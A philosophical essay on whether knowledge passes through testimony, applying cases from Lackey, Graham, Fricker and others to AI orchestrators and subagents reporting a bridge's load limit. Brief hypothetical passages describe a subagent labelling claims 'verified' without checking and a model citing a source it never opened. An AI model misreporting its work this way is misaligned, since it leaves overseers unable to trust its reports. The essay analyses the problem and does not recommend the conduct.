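In Lackey's case of the consistent liar, Bertha suffers a head injury and afterwards lies about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage adds a second lesion, which makes her misidentify animals in a fixed pattern. When she sees a deer, she now believes it is a horse, but she lies and says it was a deer. Nearly everything she says about animals is therefore true, although she does not believe it. She tells Henry that there is a deer nearby. Her lie cancels out her misidentification, and because the pattern is fixed, Henry could not easily have been misled.

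Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, holds that Henry knows by testimony, since he responds to Bertha exactly as he would to an honest witness. That seems right, given that Henry has no idea about the lesions. It is less clear that the case defeats the distributed-support principle, because in Graham's version Bertha still sees the deer as a deer before the second lesion distorts her belief, and a defender could count that perception as the basis for Henry's knowledge.

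No realistic subagent resembles Bertha, but the closest case is one with two software faults. Suppose a database has its summer and winter load limits in the wrong columns, and the subagent's script also swaps them by mistake. The faults cancel every time, unlike two slips that cancel in a single calculation, so every report is correct. But if someone repairs only one of the faults, every later report will be wrong.

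### Speakers who know and still fail to inform

Fred Dretske's wine drinker, George, recognises Médoc, a Bordeaux wine, and Chianti by taste and never confuses them. But he thinks that Tuscany, where Chianti is made, is part of Bordeaux. In Graham's version, George drinks a Médoc at a dinner party that serves both wines. The next day he tells Michael that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this, but he would have said the same after a glass of Chianti. Michael can learn at most that the wine was a Bordeaux or a Chianti.

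C. A. J. Coady objects that George is no better off than Michael, because if we describe George's evidence as a taste he takes to be Bordeaux, he too could have had it while drinking Chianti. Graham answers that the two wines taste different to George, and that his only mistake is about geography. A New Yorker who thinks New Mexico is in Mexico can still know that Wisconsin is in the United States.

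Coady also suggested that the sufficiency principle should require the speaker to be competent. Graham convincingly replies that this either fails to help or gives up the principle. In the ordinary sense, George is competent, since he could appear in court as an expert on European wines despite his one mistake. If competence instead means that he would not call a wine a Bordeaux unless it was one, then the hearer's knowledge depends on that condition rather than on what George knows.

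George could have informed Michael by saying "Médoc", which he never gets wrong. Subagents can use the same remedy. Suppose a subagent uses "load limit" both for the limit an inspector sets and for the load a bridge was built to carry. It finds the inspector's figure and reports a load limit of 18 tonnes, but it would have reported the other figure in the same words. The orchestrator could learn the limit if the subagent wrote that the inspection report sets it at 18 tonnes, because the subagent never confuses the inspection report with other documents.

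In Christopher Peacocke's example, Mary sometimes finds out whether it is raining by looking outside and sometimes by consulting an astrological table. Today she looks, sees rain and tells a caller. Mary knows that it is raining, but the caller does not, because she would just as readily have passed on what the table implied. Subagents A and C in the bridge example could be one subagent that opens the inspection report on one run and answers from trained memory on another, in identical words. If it opens the inspection report but might easily have relied on memory instead, the orchestrator is in the caller's position unless the subagent also states how it got the figure.

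Lackey's almost-liar, Jill, sees an orca while boating and tells Phil. She is reliable about whales and speaks from what she saw, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she had not seen one. Lackey concludes that Phil does not gain knowledge. Stephen Wright describes a speaker who knows a claim but asserts it only because it suits her for the listener to believe it. Graham and Bachman point out that Jill speaks because of what she knows, whereas the knowledge of Wright's speaker plays no part in what she says.

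A subagent that checks the 18 tonnes against the inspection report and writes "verified" could resemble either case. If it wrote the word because it had checked, but would have written it anyway, it resembles Jill. If it wrote the word only because its instructions require it after every claim, it resembles Wright's speaker. Either way, it would have written "verified" without checking, so the label gives the orchestrator no evidence of a check. The orchestrator can still learn the load limit from the subagent's report if the subagent would have taken the figure from a sound source regardless.

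A speaker with a bad record can still give an informative report. Graham discusses the boy who cried wolf, who finally sees a real one and warns a stranger. If fright has reformed the boy, so that he now cries "wolf" only because there is one, the stranger can learn from him despite the earlier false alarms. But if the boy tossed a coin to decide what to say, the stranger learns nothing, even though the boy knows there is a wolf. Whether the stranger learns depends on whether the boy would have cried "wolf" on this occasion if there had been none. By the same reasoning, a subagent that used to write "verified" carelessly can become informative if its software now blocks that label whenever the check has failed.

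### One careful source among careless ones

Unlike the speakers in the cases so far, Andy, a reporter in Graham's assassination case, would not have said what he did if it were false. Plotters in a small country bribe or threaten reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whatever happens. Only Andy refuses. He sees the assassination succeed and reports it. Jenny happens to buy his newspaper and believes him. Andy knows that the president was assassinated. But Jenny would have believed any of the other papers, which would have carried the story even if the president had survived. Graham concludes that she does not know that the president was assassinated.

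The verdict changes if Jenny trusts only Andy's paper and would ignore the rest. Graham compares her case to that of a father who takes a thermometer from a box in which all the thermometers but one are stuck at the same normal temperature. He does not learn his child's temperature if he picks the working one by chance, even though the reading is correct, but he does learn it if the working one has a purple label and he would never use another.

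Suppose ten subagents report on the bridge. One has opened the inspection report, and the other nine have guessed a plausible figure. The orchestrator uses whichever answer arrives first, which happens to be the careful subagent's. On Graham's view, the orchestrator does not learn the limit, because it might easily have relied on a guess. It would be in a better position if it accepted only answers with a mark that careless subagents could not produce, as the father accepts only the purple label. A quotation from the inspection report might be such a mark if software has matched it against the file, but not if a careless subagent could have invented it.

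The problem can arise with a single subagent. The same model with the same prompt may open the file on one run and skip it on the next. The runs that might have happened then correspond to the other newspapers.

Fricker disagrees with Graham about such cases. Maud usually tells her husband, Cyril, the truth when she says she worked late, but she sometimes lies to hide an affair. Cyril has good evidence of her past honesty and no reason to be suspicious. Fricker thinks that when Maud truthfully says she worked late, Cyril comes to know it, even though she might easily have lied and he would have believed her. She says the same of someone who happens to ask the only reliable informant around. She compares this to a customer who happens to walk into the only chemist's shop in town that stocks a medicine. The customer has the medicine, even though they might easily have failed to get it.

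Fricker proposes that people keep something like a list of generally reliable ways of learning things, including seeing and being told by someone who knows. On her view, a normal use of one of these ways yields knowledge, even in unusually bad surroundings. This implies that a driver who looks at the only real barn among fakes knows that it is a barn, at least if the fakes are a freak occurrence. Many philosophers would reject that conclusion, and Fricker does not claim to have settled the matter. She expects judgments about knowledge to vary with people's interests, and she agrees that someone whose belief could not easily have been false is better placed than someone who was lucky.

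If Fricker is right, the sufficiency principle can survive these cases, and the orchestrator that happened to use the careful report knows this bridge's limit. But it will still get other bridges wrong if it keeps using whichever report arrives first. A developer deciding whether to keep that arrangement needs to know how easily it leads to errors, whether or not this one answer counts as knowledge.

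Both sides can therefore separate whether a subagent knows a claim from whether its report informs, in the sense that the subagent would not easily have sent it if the claim were false. A transcript can show that the subagent opened the inspection report and read the limit correctly, which bears on whether it knows. Testing whether its own report informs requires removing the file or changing the limit and running the subagent again, because the transcript doesn't show what it would have written in those cases.

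## Theories of what the hearer's knowledge rests on

If pupils can learn about human evolution from Stella, who does not believe what she teaches, their knowledge must rest on something other than hers. Philosophers have proposed the speaker's words, the way the hearer forms the belief, the speaker's evidence, and the chain as a whole. Others hold that the speaker's knowledge does matter and try to explain away the apparent counterexamples. Each theory implies something different for an orchestrator to look for in a subagent's report.

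### Reliable statements

Jennifer Lackey holds that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs. She calls this the Statement View of testimony, in contrast to the traditional Belief View. She argues from cases in which a speaker's statements and beliefs differ in reliability. In one, a teacher named Stella makes reliable statements about evolution that she does not believe, and her pupils learn from them. In another, Jill knows that she saw an orca but would have told Phil she saw one even if she had not, so Phil does not learn from her report.

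Lackey argues that a hearer needs more than a reliable statement to gain knowledge. The hearer must also have some positive reason to trust the statement and be able to respond to reasons against it. She imagines Bill, who is incapable of distrusting his friend Sue. Sue is reliable about whales and truthfully tells him that she saw an orca. Bill has no reason to doubt her, but he would have believed her even if he had massive evidence that she was unreliable or that no orcas live in the area. Lackey concludes that he does not gain knowledge. She also thinks the hearer's surroundings matter. In another example, Pierre, newly arrived in Chicago, asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. Zoe answers correctly and would not have given that answer if it were false. Lackey still denies that Pierre knows the way, because Zoe is the only reliable person in that part of the city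 and he found her by luck.

An orchestrator whose prompt tells it to accept every report may resemble Bill. A developer could test this by putting strong evidence against a report in the orchestrator's context and checking whether it still repeats the report. If it does, then on Lackey's view it does not learn even from a reliable subagent.

Graham also thinks reliability matters more than the speaker's beliefs, but he asks why it has to be the reliability of a statement. In one of his cases, Alan has inverted colour vision and inverted colour words. A blue sky looks yellow to him, he believes it is yellow, and he uses "blue" to mean yellow. On the phone from Malibu Beach, he describes the skies to his friend Eddie as "blue". Eddie takes the word in its ordinary sense and forms a true belief, and he would not have understood Alan this way unless the sky had been blue. According to Graham,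 Eddie knows the colour of the sky. Alan never stated that the sky was blue, so the reliability of such a statement cannot explain Eddie's knowledge.

Graham and Bachman explain that Lackey would say Eddie's knowledge is not testimonial, because Alan did not testify to what Eddie learned. Graham answers with Lackey's own argument against some defenders of transmission. They define "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that came from someone else's knowledge, which excludes what Stella's pupils know. Lackey replied that if one account can cover both sorts of knowledge, there is no reason to put them in separate categories. The same reasoning favours counting Eddie with ordinary hearers, since he thinks exactly as he would if Alan's sight were normal.

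### Safe beliefs

On Graham's own account, a hearer who relies on a report knows what it says if the hearer's belief is true and has a safe basis, which in effect means that the hearer would not easily have received the message if it had been false. A belief can lack a safe basis even when the claim could not have been false. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 14 + 27 = 41 and gets the right answer. The belief is not safe, because the coin could easily have led to a false one. The account requires very little of the speaker. Carter and Nickel point out that even wind in the trees that sounded like speech could inform a listener, as long as it would not have sounded that way if the claim were false.

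Graham compares three accounts on eight cases, including Mr. Jones, Bertha and Alan. The view that hearers learn exactly when someone in the chain knows gives the wrong verdict in seven cases and no clear verdict in the eighth. The view that they learn exactly when the statement is reliable is wrong in four, and the safety account is wrong in none. These results support the safety account less than they seem to, because Graham chose the cases and supplied the correct answers. Fricker would judge two of the cases differently, because she thinks that someone who luckily asks the only reliable informant around can gain knowledge.

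A more general difficulty is that whether a belief is safe depends on how its basis is described. Suppose a subagent opens the bridge's inspection report on this run but skips it on many others, and says each time whether it opened the file. The orchestrator's belief is unsafe if its basis is "accepting what this subagent reports", but safe if its basis is "accepting a figure that this subagent took from the inspection report". Fricker calls this the generality problem, and some philosophers think it has no convincing general solution. In practice, a developer can choose between the descriptions by checking what the orchestrator responds to. If it would accept the figure whether or not the subagent mentioned the inspection report, the broader description is correct.

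Fricker also reports an objection to theories of this type from philosophers who think knowledge requires reasons a person can appreciate. A process might be perfectly reliable even though nothing in the person's perspective indicates that it is. Randy, who learned from a farmer's guess that he was trespassing, is in this position. Graham leaves open whether safety is enough for knowledge or must also come from the believer's cognitive ability. If ability is required, an orchestrator that copies every report may fail to know even when all its subagents are excellent.

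### Assuming that the speaker knows

Fricker and Faulkner object that hearers assume more than reliability. In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Fricker describes telling as an act in which a speaker offers her word. Anyone who takes her word is committed to holding that she was in a good enough position to give it, which for Fricker means that she knew. Lackey replies in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that the speaker's reliability should remain the central notion.

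As in Bradley's case, the argument is that a hearer who wrongly assumes this depends on a falsehood. It relies on the "no false lemmas" theory (a lemma is an intermediate step in reasoning), according to which a belief that depends on a falsehood is not knowledge. If the argument is applied without exception, neither Stella's pupils nor Mr. Jones's have knowledge.

Ted Warfield's watch case is a counterexample to the theory that no one can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. A man with a 7 p.m. meeting reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he is not late. The time is 2:56, so his belief about the time is false, but he plainly knows that he is not late.

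A false assumption about a speaker can still keep a hearer from knowing. The man's mistake does no harm because his glance at the watch also supports the truth that it is about three o'clock, which is all he needs. If the watch had stopped the day before and happened to show 2:58, his evidence would support no such truth, and he would not know. Stella's pupils are like the man with the working watch. They are wrong to assume that she knows, but she would teach this only if the evidence supported it, and that is enough. When an orchestrator wrongly assumes that a subagent knows a load limit that it only guessed, no such truth can replace the false assumption. The watch case therefore undermines the argument against Stella's pupils without implying that one can learn from a guess.

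Fricker could reply that taking someone's word partly means assuming that they know, so this assumption can't be replaced with another in the hearer's reasoning. But Graham notes that philosophers have described the hearer's assumption in other ways. Goldberg thinks the hearer presumes that the speaker's assertion is reliable, and Fricker suggested in 2006 that the hearer believes the speaker would not assert the claim unless it were true. On either description, Mr. Jones's pupils assume something true. Second-graders may well think only that their teacher would not tell them this if it weren't so.

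Faulkner accepts that Stella's pupils can know what she teaches them, because the scientists behind the lesson knew it. In *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, Faulkner (2018) also grants that Mr. Jones's pupils seem able to learn about the fossil. If these pupils believe that their teachers know what they teach, they have learned it despite a false belief. The claim about falsehoods therefore needs at least an exception.

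### Using a report as a sign

Audi, Fricker and Wright defend the link between testimony and the speaker's knowledge in another way. People can learn from a report as they might learn from an animal's behaviour that the weather is about to change. They need only know that the report and the fact go together, and they can even believe that the speaker does not know. On this reply, the hearers in the supposed counterexamples gain knowledge by using the report as a reliable sign, not by trusting the speaker, so the cases are not evidence about testimony.

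Graham accepts that people sometimes use reports in this way. Suppose Susan knows that her patient Phillip is in a good mood when, and only when, the sun is shining. He arrives in a good mood and says it is sunny. She believes it is sunny because of his mood, not because he said so. Similarly, someone who has been counting the speakers at a rally does not rely on the tenth speaker's word that she is the tenth.

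But Mr. Jones's pupils have no such knowledge of him. Graham again answers by comparing them with a child who has exactly the same thoughts but whose teacher knows, and argues that if that child relies on the teacher, Mr. Jones's pupils rely on theirs.

A developer can easily create exact duplicates of an orchestrator by giving the same model the same context several times, whereas exact duplicates of a human hearer are imaginary. If four subagents return the same sentence about a bridge, the orchestrator cannot take one report on trust and treat another as evidence. Its prompt can make a difference. If the prompt includes a record that this subagent's load limits were correct in 97 of 100 past checks, the orchestrator can reason from that record, whichever subagent wrote the sentence.

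Graham's answer refutes the claim that these hearers must be reading signs. It does not show that they have the same kind of knowledge as other hearers, since two people with identical thoughts can differ in what they know. A defender of transmission can add that trust involves both speaker and hearer. On Richard Moran's assurance theory, as Faulkner describes it, telling someone something means assuring them of it, which is proper only if the speaker knows or justifiably believes the claim. Mr. Jones cannot properly give that assurance, whatever the children are thinking. This is a good reason to distinguish two relations between speaker and hearer, but the children still have knowledge.

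### Passing on justification

Stephen Wright thinks that justification is more fundamental than knowledge and can pass from speaker to hearer even where knowledge does not. His argument depends on the distinction between having good grounds for a claim (propositional justification) and believing the claim because of those grounds (doxastic justification). A detective who has conclusive evidence that her brother is guilty but cannot bring herself to believe it has only propositional justification.

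On Wright's account, a speaker who has propositional justification and speaks on the basis of it can pass it to the hearer. Stella and Mr. Jones both do this, so their pupils can know what they are told. The account also explains why a speaker who knows a claim but asserts it only because it suits her passes nothing on, since she doesn't speak on the basis of her justification.

Other cases are harder for Wright. Millicent has a defeater, so it is doubtful that she still has justification to pass on. Farmer Fred never had good grounds for shouting that Randy was trespassing, and Bertha believes that the deer she reports is a horse. Graham and Bachman note that Wright is aware of the problem. Denying that Randy knows is not much of a problem, since his case was doubtful anyway, but it is harder to accept that Henry doesn't know, because he relies on Bertha's reports, which are nearly always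 accurate.

Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, proposes a requirement weaker than justification. On this view, testimonial knowledge requires only a "basic epistemic achievement" somewhere in the chain, meaning a success in making cognitive contact with reality, which can fall short of knowledge. Bertha's initial perception of the deer in Graham's version of her story may be such an achievement, but Fred's guess does not seem to be one.

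Wright's theory has a practical advantage for agent teams. It requires a developer to judge whether a subagent had adequate evidence and wrote its report because of that evidence, but not what the subagent believes. The developer can examine the evidence directly and test its influence by changing it and rerunning the subagent.

### Knowledge that no single member has

In 1993 Burge argued that understanding a speaker passes the speaker's grounds to the hearer, much as memory preserves a person's grounds over time. This is hard to apply to Mr. Jones, since no earlier person knew about his fossil. In 2013 Burge answered that the people in the chain knew it collectively. Palaeontologists knew what such fossils show, Mr. Jones knew what this one looked like, and he combined the two correctly.

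Carter and Nickel charge that this answer is dogmatic. They compare human speakers to scientific instruments that give their readings in ordinary language. People gain knowledge from such readings without supposing that the instrument knows or accepts anything, so Carter and Nickel ask why a chain of people should have to know. They suggest that Burge could point to the rational capacities with which people understand one another, which make it no accident that testimony is reliable. But this explains only why people may generally rely on what they are told, not why a particular piece of knowledge must have existed before the hearer got it.

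Examples of teamwork give better support than the cases of disbelieving teachers. Faulkner recounts Edwin Hutchins's study of how an eight-man team on the USS *Palau* brought the ship into port before satellite navigation. Every three minutes, some of the men took bearings on three landmarks and another measured the depth. A plotter drew the bearings on a chart to fix the ship's position, and checked it by comparing the charted depth with the measured one. The head of navigation then told the captain where the ship was. John Hardwig described a physics experiment on the life-span of charm particles that took 99 physicists and about 280 person-years of work, and no single person could state all the grounds for its result.

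Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or the community knows it. He preferred the second because it preserves the idea that a knower has the evidence. Whether or not he was right, his argument gives a reason, other than defending a principle about testimony, to speak of collective knowledge, and so answers part of the charge of dogmatism.

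Faulkner imagines that the ship's plotter is paranoid and believes every depth measurement is wrong, but follows the procedure anyway. The head of navigation can still learn the ship's position from him. Faulkner thinks that in the fossil case, Mr. Jones's pupils learn the same way. To test this, he supposes that nobody had known evolutionary theory, or that Mr. Jones had not known what he was looking at. In either case, nobody would be tempted to say that the children learned anything. Faulkner concludes that either someone in the chain or the chain taken collectively must know.

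The test does not establish this conclusion. Lackey and Graham make the same prediction, because Mr. Jones's statement would not have been reliable without the theory or the observation. The ship and the experiment show that knowledge can rest on pieces held by many people, but not that a reliable report gives the hearer knowledge only if the chain already has it.

Faulkner thinks there can be collective knowledge without a collective knower. In *Collective and extended knowledge* (2022), he likens such knowledge to Karl Popper's objective knowledge, which exists independently of any particular mind, as the contents of a library do. A person has it by standing in the right relation to it. If he is right, one could attribute collective knowledge to a team of subagents without deciding whether the team is itself a knower.

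### A statement that makes itself true

A case that separates Burge's view from Lackey's and Graham's must involve a reliable report for which the chain contains no materials. Horvath tried to construct such a case as a counterexample to the weakened principle that someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source for the claim other than testimony.

In his case, Peter tells people only what is true. While he is in his friend Thomas's living room, an event that happens only once in the history of the universe causes him to say that sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Human speech produces such waves, so saying this makes it true. Thomas doesn't notice that and believes the claim simply because Peter said it. Peter does not get the claim from perception, reasoning or any other source.

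Horvath argues that Thomas knows, using a safety test with two conditions. The belief must be true in all nearby situations in which Thomas forms it in the same way. Any other belief he might easily have formed in that way must also be true. Horvath needs the second condition because some beliefs are nearly impossible to get wrong. Nobody could easily be mistaken in believing that there is carbon on earth, since human bodies contain it, but someone who believed it for an absurd reason would not know it on that basis. Thomas meets both conditions. The statement could not have been false, and the event is too rare for something similar to have easily made Peter say something untrue. Horvath adds that the event does not count as Peter's source, because a source must be able to produce more than one output.

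Horvath argues that either the weakened principle is false or safety is not sufficient for knowledge, even together with justification or good evidence. He gives up the principle because safety explains so much else, including why a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

But the other option is more plausible. Thomas trusts Peter because Peter is normally careful to say only what is true, but that care had nothing to do with this statement. What Thomas relies on is therefore unconnected to what makes the statement true, even though the statement could not have been false. If a cosmic event forced the words out of Peter, it is also doubtful that he told Thomas anything.

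Even if Horvath is right, the exception covers only claims that become true when somebody utters them, and a claim about a bridge's load limit is not one of them. Horvath concludes that his principle holds in nearly all actual cases of testimonial knowledge. An orchestrator therefore still needs its subagents to have had some source for what they report about the bridge.

### Different achievements and different standards

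Most of these theories treat learning from others as another way of finding something out. The speaker acquires knowledge by looking or calculating, and the hearer then acquires it by using the testimony. Greco objects that this reduces transmission to "back-to-back cases of knowledge generation". He argues that transmission is a separate achievement with its own standards, so the receiver can skip much of the usual work of gathering and assessing evidence.

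Ólafsson sets out Greco's conditions for transmission. The speaker knows the claim and asserts it, intending to share that knowledge. The hearer understands and shares this intention, and the two act together to carry it out. The hearer's true belief is then a joint achievement, like a goal that one player sets up and another scores.

Lackey's example of Morris raises a problem for philosophers who think that knowledge is always to the knower's credit. Morris asks a stranger for directions in Chicago and gets excellent ones, but he does so little that the success hardly seems his. Yet if so small a contribution is enough for knowledge, the driver who happens to look at the one real barn among fakes seems to deserve credit too. Greco can solve the problem by saying that Morris shares in a success that belongs mainly to the stranger.

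On Greco's conditions, neither Stella nor Mr. Jones transmits knowledge to the pupils, because neither has it. The pupils could still know by meeting his standards for generating knowledge, but young children may have few grounds of their own for trusting a lesson about fossils. If so, Greco would have to either deny that the pupils know or relax one of his standards.

Ólafsson objects to the requirement of a shared intention. A child who overhears her parents discussing her Christmas present learns what it is, although they meant to keep it secret. Someone whose friend talks endlessly about Marvel superheroes may learn a lot about them without wanting to. If knowledge is transmitted in these cases, transmission does not require joint action. The objection leaves open whether transmission and generation have different standards.

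Those standards matter for agent teams. Ólafsson describes groups that practise gatekeeping, in which members assess claims from outside strictly and accept one another's claims more easily. This saves work, but if a careful member accepts a false claim, it can spread through the group because nobody checks it strictly again. And if a member wrongly rejects a true claim, the others never hear of it. More checking inside the group reduces both risks, but removing them completely would require members to check one another's claims as strictly as claims from outside, and gatekeeping would then no longer save any work.

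An orchestrator that accepts reports without checking them works as if its subagents were good gatekeepers. This arrangement also fails if a subagent only relays a claim. The orchestrator then applies the lenient standard on the assumption that the subagent applied the strict one, so neither applies the strict standard.

### The theories applied to the bridge

To compare the theories on subagents A to D, the four runs need some further details:

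- A chose the inspection report because such documents are good evidence, and copied the limit correctly.
- B used the first web page it found. The page's author had copied the figure from the engineer's report, but B would have used any other page just as readily.
- C's training left it with no information about this bridge, so it guessed a plausible figure.
- D correctly calculated a limit that nobody had worked out before, but the model still gives a different answer when asked directly. If that answer shows what D believes, D has a belief gap.

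In all four runs the report is true, and the orchestrator has some reason to trust subagents and would respond to evidence against them. None of the philosophers discusses these subagents, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their theories.

| What the orchestrator's knowledge rests on | A: inspection report | B: unknown web page | C: guess | D: new calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
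| Lackey: a reliable statement | Knows | Does not know | Does not know | Knows |
| Graham: a safe basis for the belief | Knows | Does not know | Does not know | Knows |
| Fricker: the speaker's knowledge | Knows, if A does | Knows only if B does, despite its lucky choice | Does not know | Does not know |
| Wright: the speaker's justification | Knows | Does not know, since B had little justification | Does not know | Knows |
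| Burge, and Faulkner in 2018: knowledge somewhere in the chain, perhaps collective | Knows | May know, since the engineer did | Does not know | Knows |
| Greco: transmission or generation | Knows by transmission, if A does | Knows by transmission only if B does | Does not know | Knows only by generation, with enough evidence that D's calculations are reliable |

The agreement about C depends on C having guessed. If its training had accurately preserved bridge load limits, its report could be reliable, and Lackey and Graham would not object to learning from it. D is disputed because it does not accept its own result. If it did, and counted as knowing the result, Fricker would have no reason to deny that the orchestrator could learn the limit from D, and Greco could count the report as transmission if his other conditions were met.

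## Whether a subagent's report is testimony, hearsay or an instrument reading

The transmission dispute concerns testimony, so it bears on agent teams only if subagents testify. People can learn the temperature from a talking thermometer, and nobody thinks this refutes the speaker-knowledge requirement. A subagent's report might likewise be an instrument reading. It might also be hearsay, which the subagent repeats without judging it, or testimony from a source that has no beliefs. Philosophers have defended versions of all three views, though mostly about chatbots that talk to people, not models that report to other models. The views differ in what an orchestrator must already know about a subagent to learn from it.

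### Repeating a claim without judging it

Carter and Nickel define hearsay as passing on someone's words "without taking any independent view of the reliability of the message". An eight-year-old who repeats the internet provider's instructions to his father is passing on hearsay. A testifier understands the claim and offers it from a position of expertise for the hearer to use.

The boy neither understands the instructions nor judges them, but a subagent can do one without the other. A model that reads an inspection report can usually convert the units and explain what a load limit is, so it handles the content far better than the boy does. If it copies the figure without considering whether the document deserves trust, its report is still hearsay by this definition. (Lawyers use the word more broadly, for any repetition of what someone else said. In that sense even a subagent that carefully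 assessed its source gives hearsay.)

The father learns from his son because he knows that the provider gives reliable instructions and that the boy repeats sentences accurately. An orchestrator needs to know the same two things about a relayed figure. It may have good reason to think that its subagents copy accurately, but it can't judge the reliability of a source that the report doesn't name.

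### Flat and attributed reports

Sebastian Kletzl argues that people report what others say more often than their wording suggests. Carter and Nickel recount his example of a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* who begins some sentences with "Plato said that" and leaves it out of others. She is always talking about the dialogue, because she would defend any of these sentences by pointing to the text. According to Kletzl, whether a statement is indirect depends on what the speaker would cite to defend it. Stella, the creationist teacher, would defend her lesson by pointing to biologists, so her statement about human evolution means "according to biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*". She knows that biologists say this, so she knows what she asserts.

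Carter and Nickel reply that a science lesson differs from a lecture on a literary text because pupils in a science class come to believe the claim itself, and the teacher knows this and does nothing to qualify it. This is a good reply because it depends on what the speaker leads her hearers to believe. In a second reply, about the physicists who disbelieve their own discovery, Carter and Nickel suggest that "according to the physicist, the particle exists" implies that the physicist believes it exists, which is false. But a paper can state that a particle exists whatever its author thinks, and Stella can know what it states by reading it.

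On Kletzl's reading, Stella tells the pupils only what biologists say, so they still have to get from that to the claim about human evolution. Carter and Nickel note that standard accounts of transmission may not cover this step.

In an agent team, the orchestrator's prompt determines what a subagent's answer is about, as the classroom or lecture hall does for a speaker's words. The answer "18 tonnes" is about the inspection report if the subagent was asked what figure the report gives, but about the bridge if it was asked how much the bridge can carry.

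A subagent might write "the limit is 18 tonnes" or "the inspection report gives 18 tonnes". If the authorities lowered the limit after the inspection, the flat sentence is false but the attributed one is still true. If the subagent misread a 16 as an 18, the attributed sentence is false too, but the orchestrator can find the mistake by opening one document. A subagent can know the attributed claim just by reading accurately, so its report can meet even the speaker-knowledge requirement, although the subagent may know nothing about the bridge itself. The orchestrator then has to infer the limit, which requires grounds for thinking that the inspection report is sound and current.

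On Kletzl's reading, the two sentences mean the same thing if the subagent would defend the flat one by pointing to the inspection report. But the orchestrator cannot tell from the flat sentence whether the subagent would do that, because the sentence would look the same if the subagent had used a forum post or done a calculation. The orchestrator could ask for the source, but a model can name a plausible document that it never opened, so a developer would have to check the answer against the record of the run.

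Edward Mark proposed a reading close to Kletzl's for language models in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). He treats a model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say. On his account, a person is justified in believing *p* from such an output under four conditions:

- The speaker is an authority on the subject.
- There is an utterance in which the speaker asserts *p*.
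- The model reliably reports the content of that utterance.
- The person justifiably believes that the model does so.

Subagent A, which copied the limit from the engineer's inspection report, can meet the first three conditions. Subagent C fails because it guessed. Subagent D calculated the limit correctly but also fails, because nobody had stated the limit before. Mark's account therefore suits subagents that look things up, but it doesn't explain how anyone could learn from one that works something out.

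Claims that a model draws from its training are hard to attribute. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than source identity, provenance or exact wording. If so, a model may have absorbed the engineer's figure but be unable to identify its source. If asked for one, it might cite the kind of document that usually contains such figures.

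An orchestrator can also remove a subagent's attribution. If it reads "the inspection report gives 18 tonnes" and writes "the limit is 18 tonnes", it has turned a claim about a document into a claim about a bridge. That is reasonable if it has judged the document reliable. Otherwise, the final answer looks better supported than the subagent's report, even though both rest on the same evidence.

### Reading a report like a gauge

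The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from indicators. An informant tells people something, whereas people learn from an indicator by observing it. Almotahari (2025) suggests in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models might be indicators, like reliable clocks.

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews what philosophers have required of people who learn from instruments. Keith Lehrer held that the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy, have a sound basis for thinking so, and be able to answer objections. For an instrument that reveals what the senses alone cannot, such as a microscope, the user must also trust the theory behind it. Ernest Sosa held that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they build through repeated use. Alan Millar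 emphasised the ability to recognise what an indicator shows, as a driver recognises from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full.

Sosa's requirement is hard for an orchestrator to meet. An orchestrator that starts a task with no record of earlier ones has no basis for trusting a subagent, even a reliable one, unless a developer puts the results of past checks in the orchestrator's prompt.

How much this distinction matters depends on one's view of what testimony requires. Reductionists hold that a hearer always needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, so on their view an orchestrator needs much the same evidence whether its subagents' reports are testimony or instrument readings. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker without such evidence, as long as there is no reason for doubt. An orchestrator with no record of its subagents' reliability could then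 learn from their reports if they are testimony, but not if they are instrument readings.

Freiman rejects the instrument model for conversational AI because accounts of instruments assess the device and the user's perception of it, not the content of sentences. A fuel gauge measures one quantity, but a subagent can report a bridge's load limit in one sentence and the bridge's history in the next, and a good record on load limits is little evidence that the subagent is reliable about history. A developer can keep separate records for different kinds of claim, so this difference makes the instrument model more work to apply but does not refute it.

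Courts face a similar classification problem. In a hearing transcript from U.S. Courts (2026), a witness complained that a proposed rule of evidence for generative AI gave too little guidance on what counts as a simple scientific instrument.

### The case against AI testimony

Most philosophical accounts reserve testimony for people. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to the assumptions that a testifier must have intentions, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone people can trust rather than merely rely on as they would a tool. Jennifer Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or if others reasonably take it to do so. A model's output could meet the second condition, but Lackey separately limits testimony to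 persons.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, also reject the compromise term "quasi-testimony". They hold that testimony makes sense only within human social norms, under which a dishonest speaker loses credibility and trust. They draw on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere, because if its output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, the machine has broken down. This is less convincing for language models. A subagent told to report what a document states may write 18 tonnes even though the same model answers 12 when asked directly. It is then working as intended, without lying or breaking down.

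*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that machines cannot assert or testify because they cannot be responsible for anything. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that to assert something is to take on a commitment that one may have to defend. A machine's output therefore justifies a belief only if a person vouches for it. That person need not be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably. On this view, an orchestrator cannot vouch for its subagents, and a load limit approved by ten models would still need a person to vouch for it.

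But Sparrow and Flenady accept Brandom's point that if a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" at red things, a listener who knows this can infer that something red is nearby. In the same way, a subagent's test results give its developer a reason to believe its reports. When a person vouches for a figure, others have someone to question and blame. That matters a great deal if a bridge collapses under a lorry, but it doesn't make the figure more likely to be right.

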